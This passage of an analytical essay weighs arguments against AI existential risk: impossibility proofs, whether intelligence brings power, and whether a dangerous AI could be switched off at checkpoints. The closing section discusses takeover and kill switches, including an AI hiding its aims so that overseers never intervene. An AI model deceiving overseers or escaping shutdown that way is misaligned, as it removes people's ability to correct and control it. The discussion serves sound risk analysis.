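The reply about culture is weaker, because Chollet can point to a relevant difference. He thinks humans outdo other animals largely because they have accumulated knowledge over thousands of years, and that a clever human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". On this view, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence of what a better brain could do alone. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised among people does not develop human-level abilities. And an AI would not need thousands of years to accumulate this knowledge, because it could read what people have already written. *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post by a sympathetic reader of Chollet, adds that his point about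 civilisation rules out only a lone superintelligence that appears from nowhere. A society of people and machines might also become dangerous, and might be harder to make safe than a single program.

Besides chimpanzees, Yudkowsky uses the game of Go as a counterexample. Chollet's argument seems to assume that no single system can get much further on a problem than civilisation has got by working hard on it. Go players had built up their knowledge of the game over centuries. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, surpassed all of it in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games. This refutes the assumption as a universal claim. Someone could still defend it for AI design, since Go has fixed rules and a clear winner and a computer can easily play millions of games, whereas research requires experiments. Yudkowsky demands that anyone who relies on such a special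 case spell it out and give a reason to believe it.

In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky does not try to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. He writes that even if one is impossible, people should not accept invalid arguments for that conclusion.

### No free lunch

Chollet supported his thesis with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than random chance on average across all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

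A small example shows why the theorem is true. Someone flips a coin three times, and a predictor guesses each result knowing only the earlier ones. There are eight possible sequences of heads (H) and tails (T). The table shows how many guesses three rules get right. "Always heads" guesses heads every time. "Repeat" and "Switch" both guess heads on the first flip, then "Repeat" guesses the same as the last result and "Switch" guesses the opposite.

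| Sequence | Always heads | Repeat | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| HTH | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| HTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| THH | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| TTH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Every rule for guessing the next flip is right half the time, because whatever the results so far, exactly half of the sequences that begin that way continue with heads. For example, four sequences begin with H. Two of them have H next and two have T, so any guess about the second flip is right in two cases out of four.

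The calculation gives all eight sequences equal weight, which assumes that past results don't help predict future ones. If the coin always lands the same way, only HHH and TTT occur. "Repeat" then gets five guesses out of six right, "Always heads" gets three and "Switch" gets one. If the results always alternate, only HTH and THT occur, and "Switch" gets five out of six. With longer sequences, a rule could first check which pattern holds and then follow it, and so do well in both cases.

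Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of being heads, so four heads in a row make the probability 5/6. A predictor who thinks all sequences equally likely would still say 1/2 after a thousand heads. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias in a coin, and if the coin is fair, it soon predicts close to 1/2 and does almost as well as the predictor who always says 1/2. But on HTTHTTHTT it settles on a probability of about 1/3 for heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every flip. Some methods can therefore learn more kinds of pattern than others, and nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from learning more kinds than people can.

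The theorem applies to brains as much as to computers. If it ruled out any useful kind of general intelligence, it would rule out ours. Chollet partly accepts this, saying that human intelligence is specialised too. His position is consistent, but the theorem then no longer supports the conclusion he needs. If people lack general intelligence in the theorem's sense, a machine could lack it as well and still outperform them at science, engineering and war. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of the essay, includes the remark that a superintelligent machine would be as helpless as a human in a universe of pure randomness, which has no bearing on what it could do in this one. The counter-parody refutes this argument outright, and I see no way to restate the argument while still relying on the theorem.

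*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the theorems uninteresting as they stand, because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments when most would do. The post then suggests that even this much generality may be very hard to produce. That claim might be true, and people are not a counterexample to it, because something can be very hard to produce and still exist.

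Chollet's situational thesis also survives in a weaker form. Yudkowsky agrees that any learner needs some experience before it can do well in a particular environment, but objects that this does not tell us how much a machine would need, or whether gathering it would take three days or three decades. An AI that could learn to control an octopus's body in three days would hardly be reassuring. The later *Future of AI* chapter of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, argues more specifically that language models do not really pick up new skills from a few examples, and instead reapply functions they memorised in training. Human intelligence does not refute this, since brains may learn in some other way. The claim can only be tested with evidence about the models themselves.

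### Gödel's theorem

Yudkowsky says the standard reply to people who use Gödel's theorem to argue against artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "Why doesn't your argument rule out humans?" AGI means AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known version of the Gödel argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books from 1989 onwards. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) cites both to argue against AGI.

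Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any such system that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, usually called G, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system proved G, then G would be false. The system can also verify that the proof exists, so it would prove that G is false and contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and so G is true. Lucas based his argument on this result.

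1. A machine that does mathematics can prove only the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot prove the system's sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. This holds for every machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

Lucas and Penrose can easily answer Yudkowsky's question, because they think that humans are not machines of this kind and that the limit therefore does not apply to people. Their argument depends on that difference, and a risk proponent who only points out that humans exist has missed it.

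Alan Turing had identified the real difficulty with an early form of the objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Gödel's theorem sets a limit for each particular machine, but people had asserted without proof that no such limit applies to the human intellect. Turing added that defeating one machine does not defeat all machines, since another may be able to answer the same question. For example, adding G to the system as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves G immediately, although it has a new unprovable sentence of its own.

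The problem is in step 3. The mathematician can prove only that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and the system can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians have good reason to believe that familiar systems are consistent, but nobody knows that a system reproducing everything a human mathematician could ever prove would be, because human reasoning contains plenty of mistakes.

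C. H. Whiteley published a better counter-parody in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true and assert it, but Lucas would contradict himself by doing so. Nobody concludes that the rest of us have a kind of insight that Lucas lacked. The parody is fair because, like Lucas's own argument, it infers that a reasoner is generally inferior from the fact that there is a sentence that reasoner cannot assert.

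Defenders of the argument can restate it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose allows human thought to be computational in some sense, though not in a way an ordinary computer could carry out. That position is coherent, but Gödel's theorem no longer gives it much support, and its defenders would need evidence from physics or neuroscience that brains work this way. Even if they found it, superhuman AI could still be possible. A machine could outperform people at engineering or strategy without being able to recognise every true sentence of arithmetic, and engineers might learn to build devices that use the same physics as the brain.

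### Learning to behave like a human

A more recent argument for impossibility comes from complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Sceptics like this field partly because it defines difficulty precisely, and *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026) recommends it for that reason as a firmer foundation for thinking about what AI can and cannot do. The most ambitious attempt is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which claims to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*³. For an intractable problem, the time might grow like 2ⁿ instead. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

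The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She draws samples from a distribution *D* of situations paired with the behaviours that people display in them, and the data contain no errors. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that meets this condition for situations *s* drawn from *D*:

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*(*s*)] ≥ |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

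*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*(*s*) is the set of behaviours that a person might display in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and people might display four of them, it is about 0.4%. The program only has to beat that chance by a margin ε(*n*), which may be tiny but must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia's own chance of success may be similarly small. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and prove that it is intractable by linking it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance.

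1. In Perfect-vs-Chance, one receives samples of inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1. Either some short and efficient program predicts the second item perfectly from the first, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable.
2. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. One could run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on new samples, repeat this many times and keep the best program.
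3. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
4. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Nothing can do that, so no such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on them, and so would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The main text accompanying the proof describes *D* as a distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works for any *D*. Human behaviour has a lot of structure; chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient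 program could produce, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s. The error resembles the one about the no free lunch theorem, except that Chollet relied on an average over all problems and this proof relies on the worst case.

Guerzhoy illustrates this with a parody that replaces human behaviour throughout the proof with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would rule out learning to classify those photographs, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no computer can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivially easy. Unlike Gaunilo in his parody about the island, Guerzhoy also explains where the proof goes wrong.

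One suggested repair to the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so the record of their behaviour includes patterns as hard as any others. Guerzhoy replies that the patterns may be much easier to learn if the data include the intermediate steps, and that if the data leave them out, the task can become unnatural, like predicting the output of a secret code without seeing the key. A repaired proof would also have to define human-like behaviour precisely and take account of inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a method good at learning some patterns and bad at others. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because their design suits natural images. Perhaps nobody will ever find equally suitable biases for general intelligence, but no one has proved this.

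Guerzhoy's parody refutes the proof without mentioning human intelligence. Asking why the argument does not rule out humans is less decisive here, because van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought may be an efficient computation. They deny that anyone can *find* a program for it from data with a feasible amount of computation, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. The best answer critics have to the whole strategy is that the existence of humans proves only that some physical process produces intelligence. That process included billions of years of evolution, and it does not follow that training a neural network can do the same with feasible resources.

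Guerzhoy tries to strengthen the human counterexample in his 2026 paper. He argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, and physical processes on Earth produced them anyway, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened or P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists reject P = NP, and sceptical arguments from complexity usually assume it is false. I think this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because intractability describes how the computation required grows as a problem gets larger, whereas evolution succeeded at one size, with a planet's resources and no requirement to match a given record of behaviour. The same point about growth also weakens the sceptics' argument. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that results in complexity theory mainly concern the limiting behaviour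 of fully general solutions, so they are a poor guide to how much computation one particular case requires.

Children are a better counterexample than evolution. They observe what people do in various situations and, from a feasible amount of experience, learn to act like people far more often than chance would predict. If thought is computation, as the paper grants, a child's brain runs a learning method that works on human behaviour, and Dr. Ingenia could use it because she is allowed any method. A defender of the proof can reply that children are born with brains prepared by evolution, and that they learn by acting and being corrected as well as by watching. Both points are true, but they turn the argument into a claim about how hard it is for engineers to find a method as good as a child's, which the theorem does not measure.

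The dispute is unresolved. Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. In the same year, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeated the claim of intractability, added that the Sun will die out before anyone creates AGI, and did not discuss the objection. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible.

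Even a repaired proof would not address much of what worries people who warn about AI risk. The formal problem is to behave as people do, and a system can fail at that by behaving better. AlphaGo Zero did not learn Go from records of human play, and it won even though some of its moves would have been poor predictions of what a human player would do.

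## Does intelligence give power? The comparison with chimpanzees

An AI smarter than people would still need power to take control from them, and many critics doubt that intelligence would provide it. In the essay that Yudkowsky answered for MIRI, Chollet wrote that "intelligence is not a superpower", because exceptional intelligence does not on its own give someone proportionally exceptional power. He argued that if it did, people with very high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world. He therefore expected a superhuman AI in a human body to achieve about as much as a clever person does.

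The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view after someone pressed him to define intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls answering that it is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he now points out, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people do not have the most of it: "The physicists are not running the world." Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that make other people cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and training an AI to write better code does not give it that legitimacy. He accepts that an AI could also have a politician's skills and drives.

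Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish intelligence from power more sharply. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which changed the world gradually while people stayed in charge of it. Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes their statement that intelligence "is not the property at stake". They think that power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters, and that humans have gained it through technology. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a summary that presents this distinction as a rebuttal of the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous.

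Patel's anecdote shows why the definitions matter. If intelligence simply means success in achieving goals, then it brings power by definition. There is something to dispute only if intelligence means something narrower, such as the ability to learn, reason and plan. Power can then mean roughly what Bales, following Carlsmith, takes it to mean in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*: anything that, like money, helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal.

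### The counter-parody

Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion credit intelligence with almost supernatural power over the environment. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee. His reply can be put as a parody, as follows.

1. Greater intelligence does not confer power.
2. Humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in being more intelligent.
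3. So humans should have no great power over chimpanzees.

The conclusion is false. More than eight billion people are alive, compared with perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 wild chimpanzees, and people decide whether those chimpanzees keep their forests. Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their weight, so strength does not explain the difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor might reject the second premise, since they deny that anyone can rank species on a single scale of intelligence. Alexander answers them with another parody, Garfinkel and colleagues' *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), which uses the same kind of reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, since a 40-foot snake six inches wide is longer than a person but much thinner, and a hollow object can have a large volume and little mass. But a jumbo jet is still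 larger than a human by any sensible measure.

This parody shows that "the comparison is meaningless" does not follow from "there is no single scale", but it does not show that AI will resemble the jumbo jet. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems may fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that excellent results on one kind of test do not justify assumptions about others. An AI could therefore surpass people at mathematics and remain worse than them at the tasks that bring power.

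The larger problem is that none of these critics asserts the first premise. Chollet wrote that intelligence does not bring *proportionally* exceptional power *on its own*, which could be true even though humans dominate chimpanzees. The counter-parody is much more effective against his evidence, which is that the cleverest people do not rule the world.

### Why the cleverest people are a poor guide

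Chollet is right about the people. Strenze (2007), in *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success*, combined many long-running studies and found a correlation of more than 0.5 between intelligence and later education, but only about 0.2 between intelligence and later income. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, compared the military test scores of more than a million Swedish men with their careers. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but hardly any of the men who scored that high run a large company.

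A weak correlation among people is still compatible with a decisive effect across a bigger gap. Suppose, for illustration, that each standard deviation of intelligence (15 IQ points) adds 0.2 standard deviations of power, and that all the other influences on power are independent of intelligence and follow a bell curve. The chance that the more intelligent of two individuals is also the more powerful then depends on how far apart they are:

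| Gap in intelligence | Chance that the more intelligent one has more power |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 56% |
| 5 standard deviations | 76% |
| 10 standard deviations | 93% |
| 20 standard deviations | 99.8% |

Two healthy adults rarely differ by more than five or six standard deviations, so we would see physicists working for politicians whether or not a gap of 20 is decisive. But the table also depends on the effect continuing in a straight line far beyond the measured range, which a critic who believes in diminishing returns will deny. Data about people cannot settle the question for either side because they don't cover gaps that large.

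Yudkowsky gives a biological reason why the gaps in intelligence between people are small. If a new mental faculty needed ten genes working together, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten. Natural selection would therefore only weakly favour each gene for its part in the faculty. As a result, almost every member of a species has the same complex faculties, and a genius has a better-tuned version of them. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Humans and chimpanzees presumably differ by whole faculties, and an AI might differ from humans by more than that.

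His example of a machine passing the limits of human variation is again AlphaGo Zero. No human, not even the mathematician John von Neumann, could have worked out Go strategy without help and then beaten the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero taught itself and won 100 games out of 100 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, so this human limit does not apply to all minds.

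The objection that Go is a closed game applies here too. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such rapid practice with self-driving cars, where a similar cycle of practice and improvement took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. They expect the same difficulty wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug testing and economic policy.

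Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after ten or twenty hours. In his view, self-driving cars were slow to learn because their software needed far more data than a person does, and nobody has shown that future AI must have the same weakness. This is a good answer about driving, although teenagers also have years of experience of moving around in the world. It is less convincing about drug trials, which take a long time partly because diseases and side effects take time to develop.

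AlphaGo Zero's mastery of Go brought it no money, allies or control of anything outside the game. Its success shows that we can't infer a limit on machine performance from the best human performance, but it leaves open whether superhuman performance would bring control of the world.

### Humans before farming

The best-known reply to the chimpanzee comparison is that intelligence alone did not make humans dominant. In a passage from *Better without AI*, quoted in a comment on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, he writes, apparently because of cultural evolution and without any increase in innate intelligence. Magnus Vinding argues similarly in *Reflections on Intelligence*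 (2016), stressing that humans also owe their abilities to their hands, their speech and the tools they inherit.

The archaeological record supports much of this. The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils are about 300,000 years old. The dates below are also approximate.

| Development | Years ago | Share of our species' existence since then |
|---|---|---|
| People reach Australia | 50,000 or more | 17% or more |
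| Farming begins | 12,000 | 4% |
| Writing begins | 5,000 | 2% |
| Steam engines pump water from mines | 300 | 0.1% |

Brain size changed little over this period, but the population has grown more than a thousandfold since before farming, when there were perhaps a few million people. One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports his opponents. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew the relation between temperature and pressure on which it depends. He compares this gap to a smaller version of the one between humans and chimpanzees. But the people of 1517 were as intelligent as we are; they lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge.

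Chapman nevertheless overstates the case. Long before anyone farmed, people had learned to control fire, sew clothes and build boats, and had spread from Africa to Australia, the Arctic and the Americas. Chimpanzees never left the forests and savannas of equatorial Africa. Humans were the more powerful species tens of thousands of years before the first city, even if they could not yet threaten every forest on Earth.

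*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises a different doubt, that risk proponents rely on a single case. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and are cleverer, but they do not control the leopards, which sometimes kill them. The post's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area rules it. It looks more as if humans have crossed a threshold that no other animal has. There may be another threshold between humans and future AI, but the author has seen no good reason to be, say, 90% confident that there is.

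### What children can do that apes cannot

Risk proponents can answer that chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate knowledge. The two lineages separated roughly six or seven million years ago, and only humans built up a large stock of it. If culture made the difference, something about humans must have made that culture possible.

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). Some tests were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, judging quantities or using a tool. Others were social, such as following a pointing finger or copying someone's solution to a problem.

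| | Physical tests: correct | Social tests: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about a third |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about a third |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects, but they were about twice as good at learning from and communicating with others. The children were very young and many of the apes were much older, so the study does not show that adult humans reason no better than apes. It does suggest that children develop social skills first and then use them to acquire many of their other skills.

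*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean and colleagues, 2012) tested whether members of a group could build on each other's discoveries. It used a puzzle box with three stages, each depending on the one before and giving a better reward. After about 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-old children, at least two members reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and imitated each other and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees did hardly any of this.

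The difference between the species is not absolute, since chimpanzees can evidently learn a skill that they would not have invented. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees Use Social Information to Acquire a Skill They Fail to Innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees another puzzle, and none solved it in three months. After the researchers trained a demonstrator in each group, 14 of the others learned the solution. But chimpanzees rarely improve on a skill they have learned and pass on the improvement.

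These results change what the cumulative-culture reply can establish. Learning from others is itself a mental ability. If "intelligence" includes it, then humans became powerful partly because they were better at this kind of intelligence, which gave them power through culture. If "intelligence" covers only the reasoning a person can do alone, the critics are right that the chimpanzee comparison provides little evidence about whether it gives power. A risk proponent then has to argue that AI will have the abilities behind human culture, since calling AI intelligent would not establish that it has them.

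### Would AI gain a similar advantage?

Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* list several reasons to think it would. Language models already learn from far more text than anyone could read. An expert takes 20 or 30 years to train and then grows old and dies, but a developer can copy a trained model in minutes. One system could be expert in every field at once and notice connections that specialists miss.

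Others in the same discussion doubt that this amounts to a second leap. One argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or does not, so AI could differ from people only in how fast it does so. The post's author also suspects that accumulating knowledge much better matters less than being able to accumulate it at all. Another commenter notes that language models depend heavily on what people have already written. A developer who had today's computers and programs in 1950, but no internet for the models to learn from, might not have got much out of them. On this view, an AI can catch up with human culture quickly, but going beyond it requires new discoveries, which take longer than reading.

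Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) debated the point in an online conversation. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, at first found it persuasive that AI might leap ahead as humans leapt ahead of other animals. He became less convinced when he looked at the details, because a sharp cultural shift caused part of the human leap and AI training will not include one. He thinks the shift was sharp because there was nobody to learn from. If another intelligent species had already had a culture, our ancestors would have picked it up gradually. In his view, AI already has human culture to learn from, and at every stage people will do whatever it cannot yet do.

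Yudkowsky answered that AI will have advantages that humans lacked. He said that human brains do not "scale and mesh", whereas a developer might run more and more of an AI, and he described the result as "like communication between humans, but squared". In his reply to Chollet, he illustrated how badly people combine their abilities with a 1999 game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents, who discussed their moves in an online forum with the help of four strong players. Ngo objected in 2021 that it was hard to make a trained network better by giving it more computing power while it runs. That objection is much weaker now, because current models do better when they reason for longer, and developers routinely run many copies on one problem.

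Yudkowsky also expects thresholds in AI development because there was one in the history of humanity. He says that people imagine smooth AI development only because they do not yet know the details. The human precedent is a reason not to rule out a sudden jump, but we cannot infer from one past threshold where the next is or how much it will matter. Ngo's argument is better on how suddenly AI will gain influence. It does not show that AI's eventual influence will be limited, because a gradual rise can still be large.

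### Four claims about intelligence and power

"Intelligence does not confer power" can mean at least four things, and the chimpanzee comparison bears on them very differently.

| Claim | Effect of the chimpanzee comparison |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant: intelligence makes no difference to power. | Refutes it, provided that "intelligence" includes the ability to learn from others. |
| Insufficient: intelligence brings power only together with other things, such as tools, allies and authority. | Does not refute it. Human history before farming supports it. |
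| Diminishing: each increase in intelligence brings less power than the last. | Shows that the returns had not run out at the chimpanzee level. Says nothing about the human level. |
| Slow: intelligence brings power only after a long delay. | Does not refute it. The human delay was very long. |

Patel argues that intelligence is not enough for power. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient. However, it argues that an AI could hire people and other AIs, just as powerful people get the benefit of high intelligence by hiring physicists. One of Patel's readers asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Other traits may decide who wins, but only among people clever enough to compete.

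Patel thinks intelligence matters a great deal for groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. That makes a lone genius machine less of a worry, but it hardly shows that people would stay in control. A reply to the Effective Altruism Forum version of his essay imagines thousands of copies of an AI that combines a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. The copies would have their own means of cooperating, and unlike the firms in Grace's parody, they might not depend on human employees.

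The cleverer side can also lose some contests. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses face, but if neither swerves both may die. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins against a rational opponent, who then has no better option than to swerve. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses this to argue that chess and Go are misleading models of conflict. The example does show that the better strategist doesn't always win, but it is less reassuring when the gap in intelligence is large, since people never needed to win a game of Chicken against chimpanzees to cut down their forests.

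Diminishing returns would be more reassuring if they had already set in. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a later statement by Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvement is marginal. This may be true, but a chimpanzee could have said the same about chimpanzee intelligence, and the comparison gives no way to measure how close human intelligence already is to its limit.

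Narayanan and Kapoor do better by naming particular tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because human performance is already close to the "irreducible error". In forecasting, this is the error that remains when someone uses the available information perfectly. Suppose that, given this information, an event has a 70% chance of happening. A standard measure of error, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.21. A slightly worse one says 60% and has an average error of 0.22. No forecaster, however intelligent, could get below 0.21 on average without new information.

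Alexander accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the human level. He compares this to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. Pundits seemed to be the best forecasters until the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with good tools then did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that they never meant a fixed biological limit, since people improve through training, better data and tools, including AI. They claim that, unlike in chess, a huge amount of computation brings no decisive advantage in forecasting.

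*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that both predictions are on track to be proved false. It reports that language models now forecast better than the median member of the public and trail superforecasters by about 20%, a gap that the Forecasting Research Institute's extrapolation shows closing by mid-2027. Matching superforecasters would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, though, since they predicted that AI would not clearly surpass people. The post also cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than a human in one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can persuade them to harm themselves. The evidence so far is a reason not to be complacent about either task, but it doesn't show that AI has passed the limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

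The critics mainly argue that power will come slowly. AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, and institutions, laws and habits limit how fast they do so. An AI that improved its own design would still face those limits. The gap of nearly 300,000 years between the earliest human fossils and farming is consistent with this, although humans spent much of that time acquiring knowledge that an AI now gets in training. The critics can also point to a strong relevant difference between the two cases, which is that people can design AI, test it and choose when to release it, while chimpanzees had no such control over humans.

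How much that helps depends on whether people keep the choice. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, so they expect advances in AI to make people more capable too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by definition, because it credits every gain in AI to the human side. In chess, a human and a computer together were for a time stronger than a computer alone, but since about 2013 the human has added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess and attribute it to the speed of computers. Their comparison also assumes that the AI keeps working for the people using it, which risk proponents say no one can yet guarantee.

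## Can a dangerous AI simply be switched off? The comparison with malicious software

If an AI stopped serving the people who use it, they could try to switch it off. Some critics think this would be so easy that nobody needs to worry about losing control. President Trump said of dangerous machines that we "always have something to stop them". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* took this as a hint at kill switches. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

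### The checkpoints argument

Other people have given more careful versions of this argument. In 2016, when asked about an AI that causes human extinction, Eric Schmidt, a former Google CEO, asked in reply whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) combines his reply with points from the psychologist Steven Pinker and from a 2023 essay by Blake Richards and three other researchers, and calls the result the Checkpoints for Intervention argument.

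1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people are able to prevent the catastrophe.

People who make this argument grant, for the sake of discussion, that superintelligence is possible and its goals might conflict with ours. Pinker's answer to the idea of a malevolent, tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Richards and his co-authors stress that AI depends on people for energy, chips and buildings. They expect a superintelligence to realise this and protect us, much as we have reason to protect the plants that make our oxygen.

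For now, the physical facts support the view that a dangerous AI can be switched off. The most capable models run on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city and that need cooling, spare parts and staff. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", because someone can just unplug a cable.

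Several checkpoints are also much safer than one. Suppose people have only a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous AI at each checkpoint. If the five checkpoints are independent, the AI gets past all of them about 3% of the time. But they may not be independent, because one failure could disable them all. If there is a 20% chance that the AI hides its aims so well that nobody sees a reason to intervene, its overall chance of getting through rises to 22.5%. Most of that risk comes from the one shared failure, so extra checkpoints of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

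The conclusion is also only that people are *able* to prevent a catastrophe. Much of the dispute about kill switches is about whether they would do so.

### Viruses and Bitcoin

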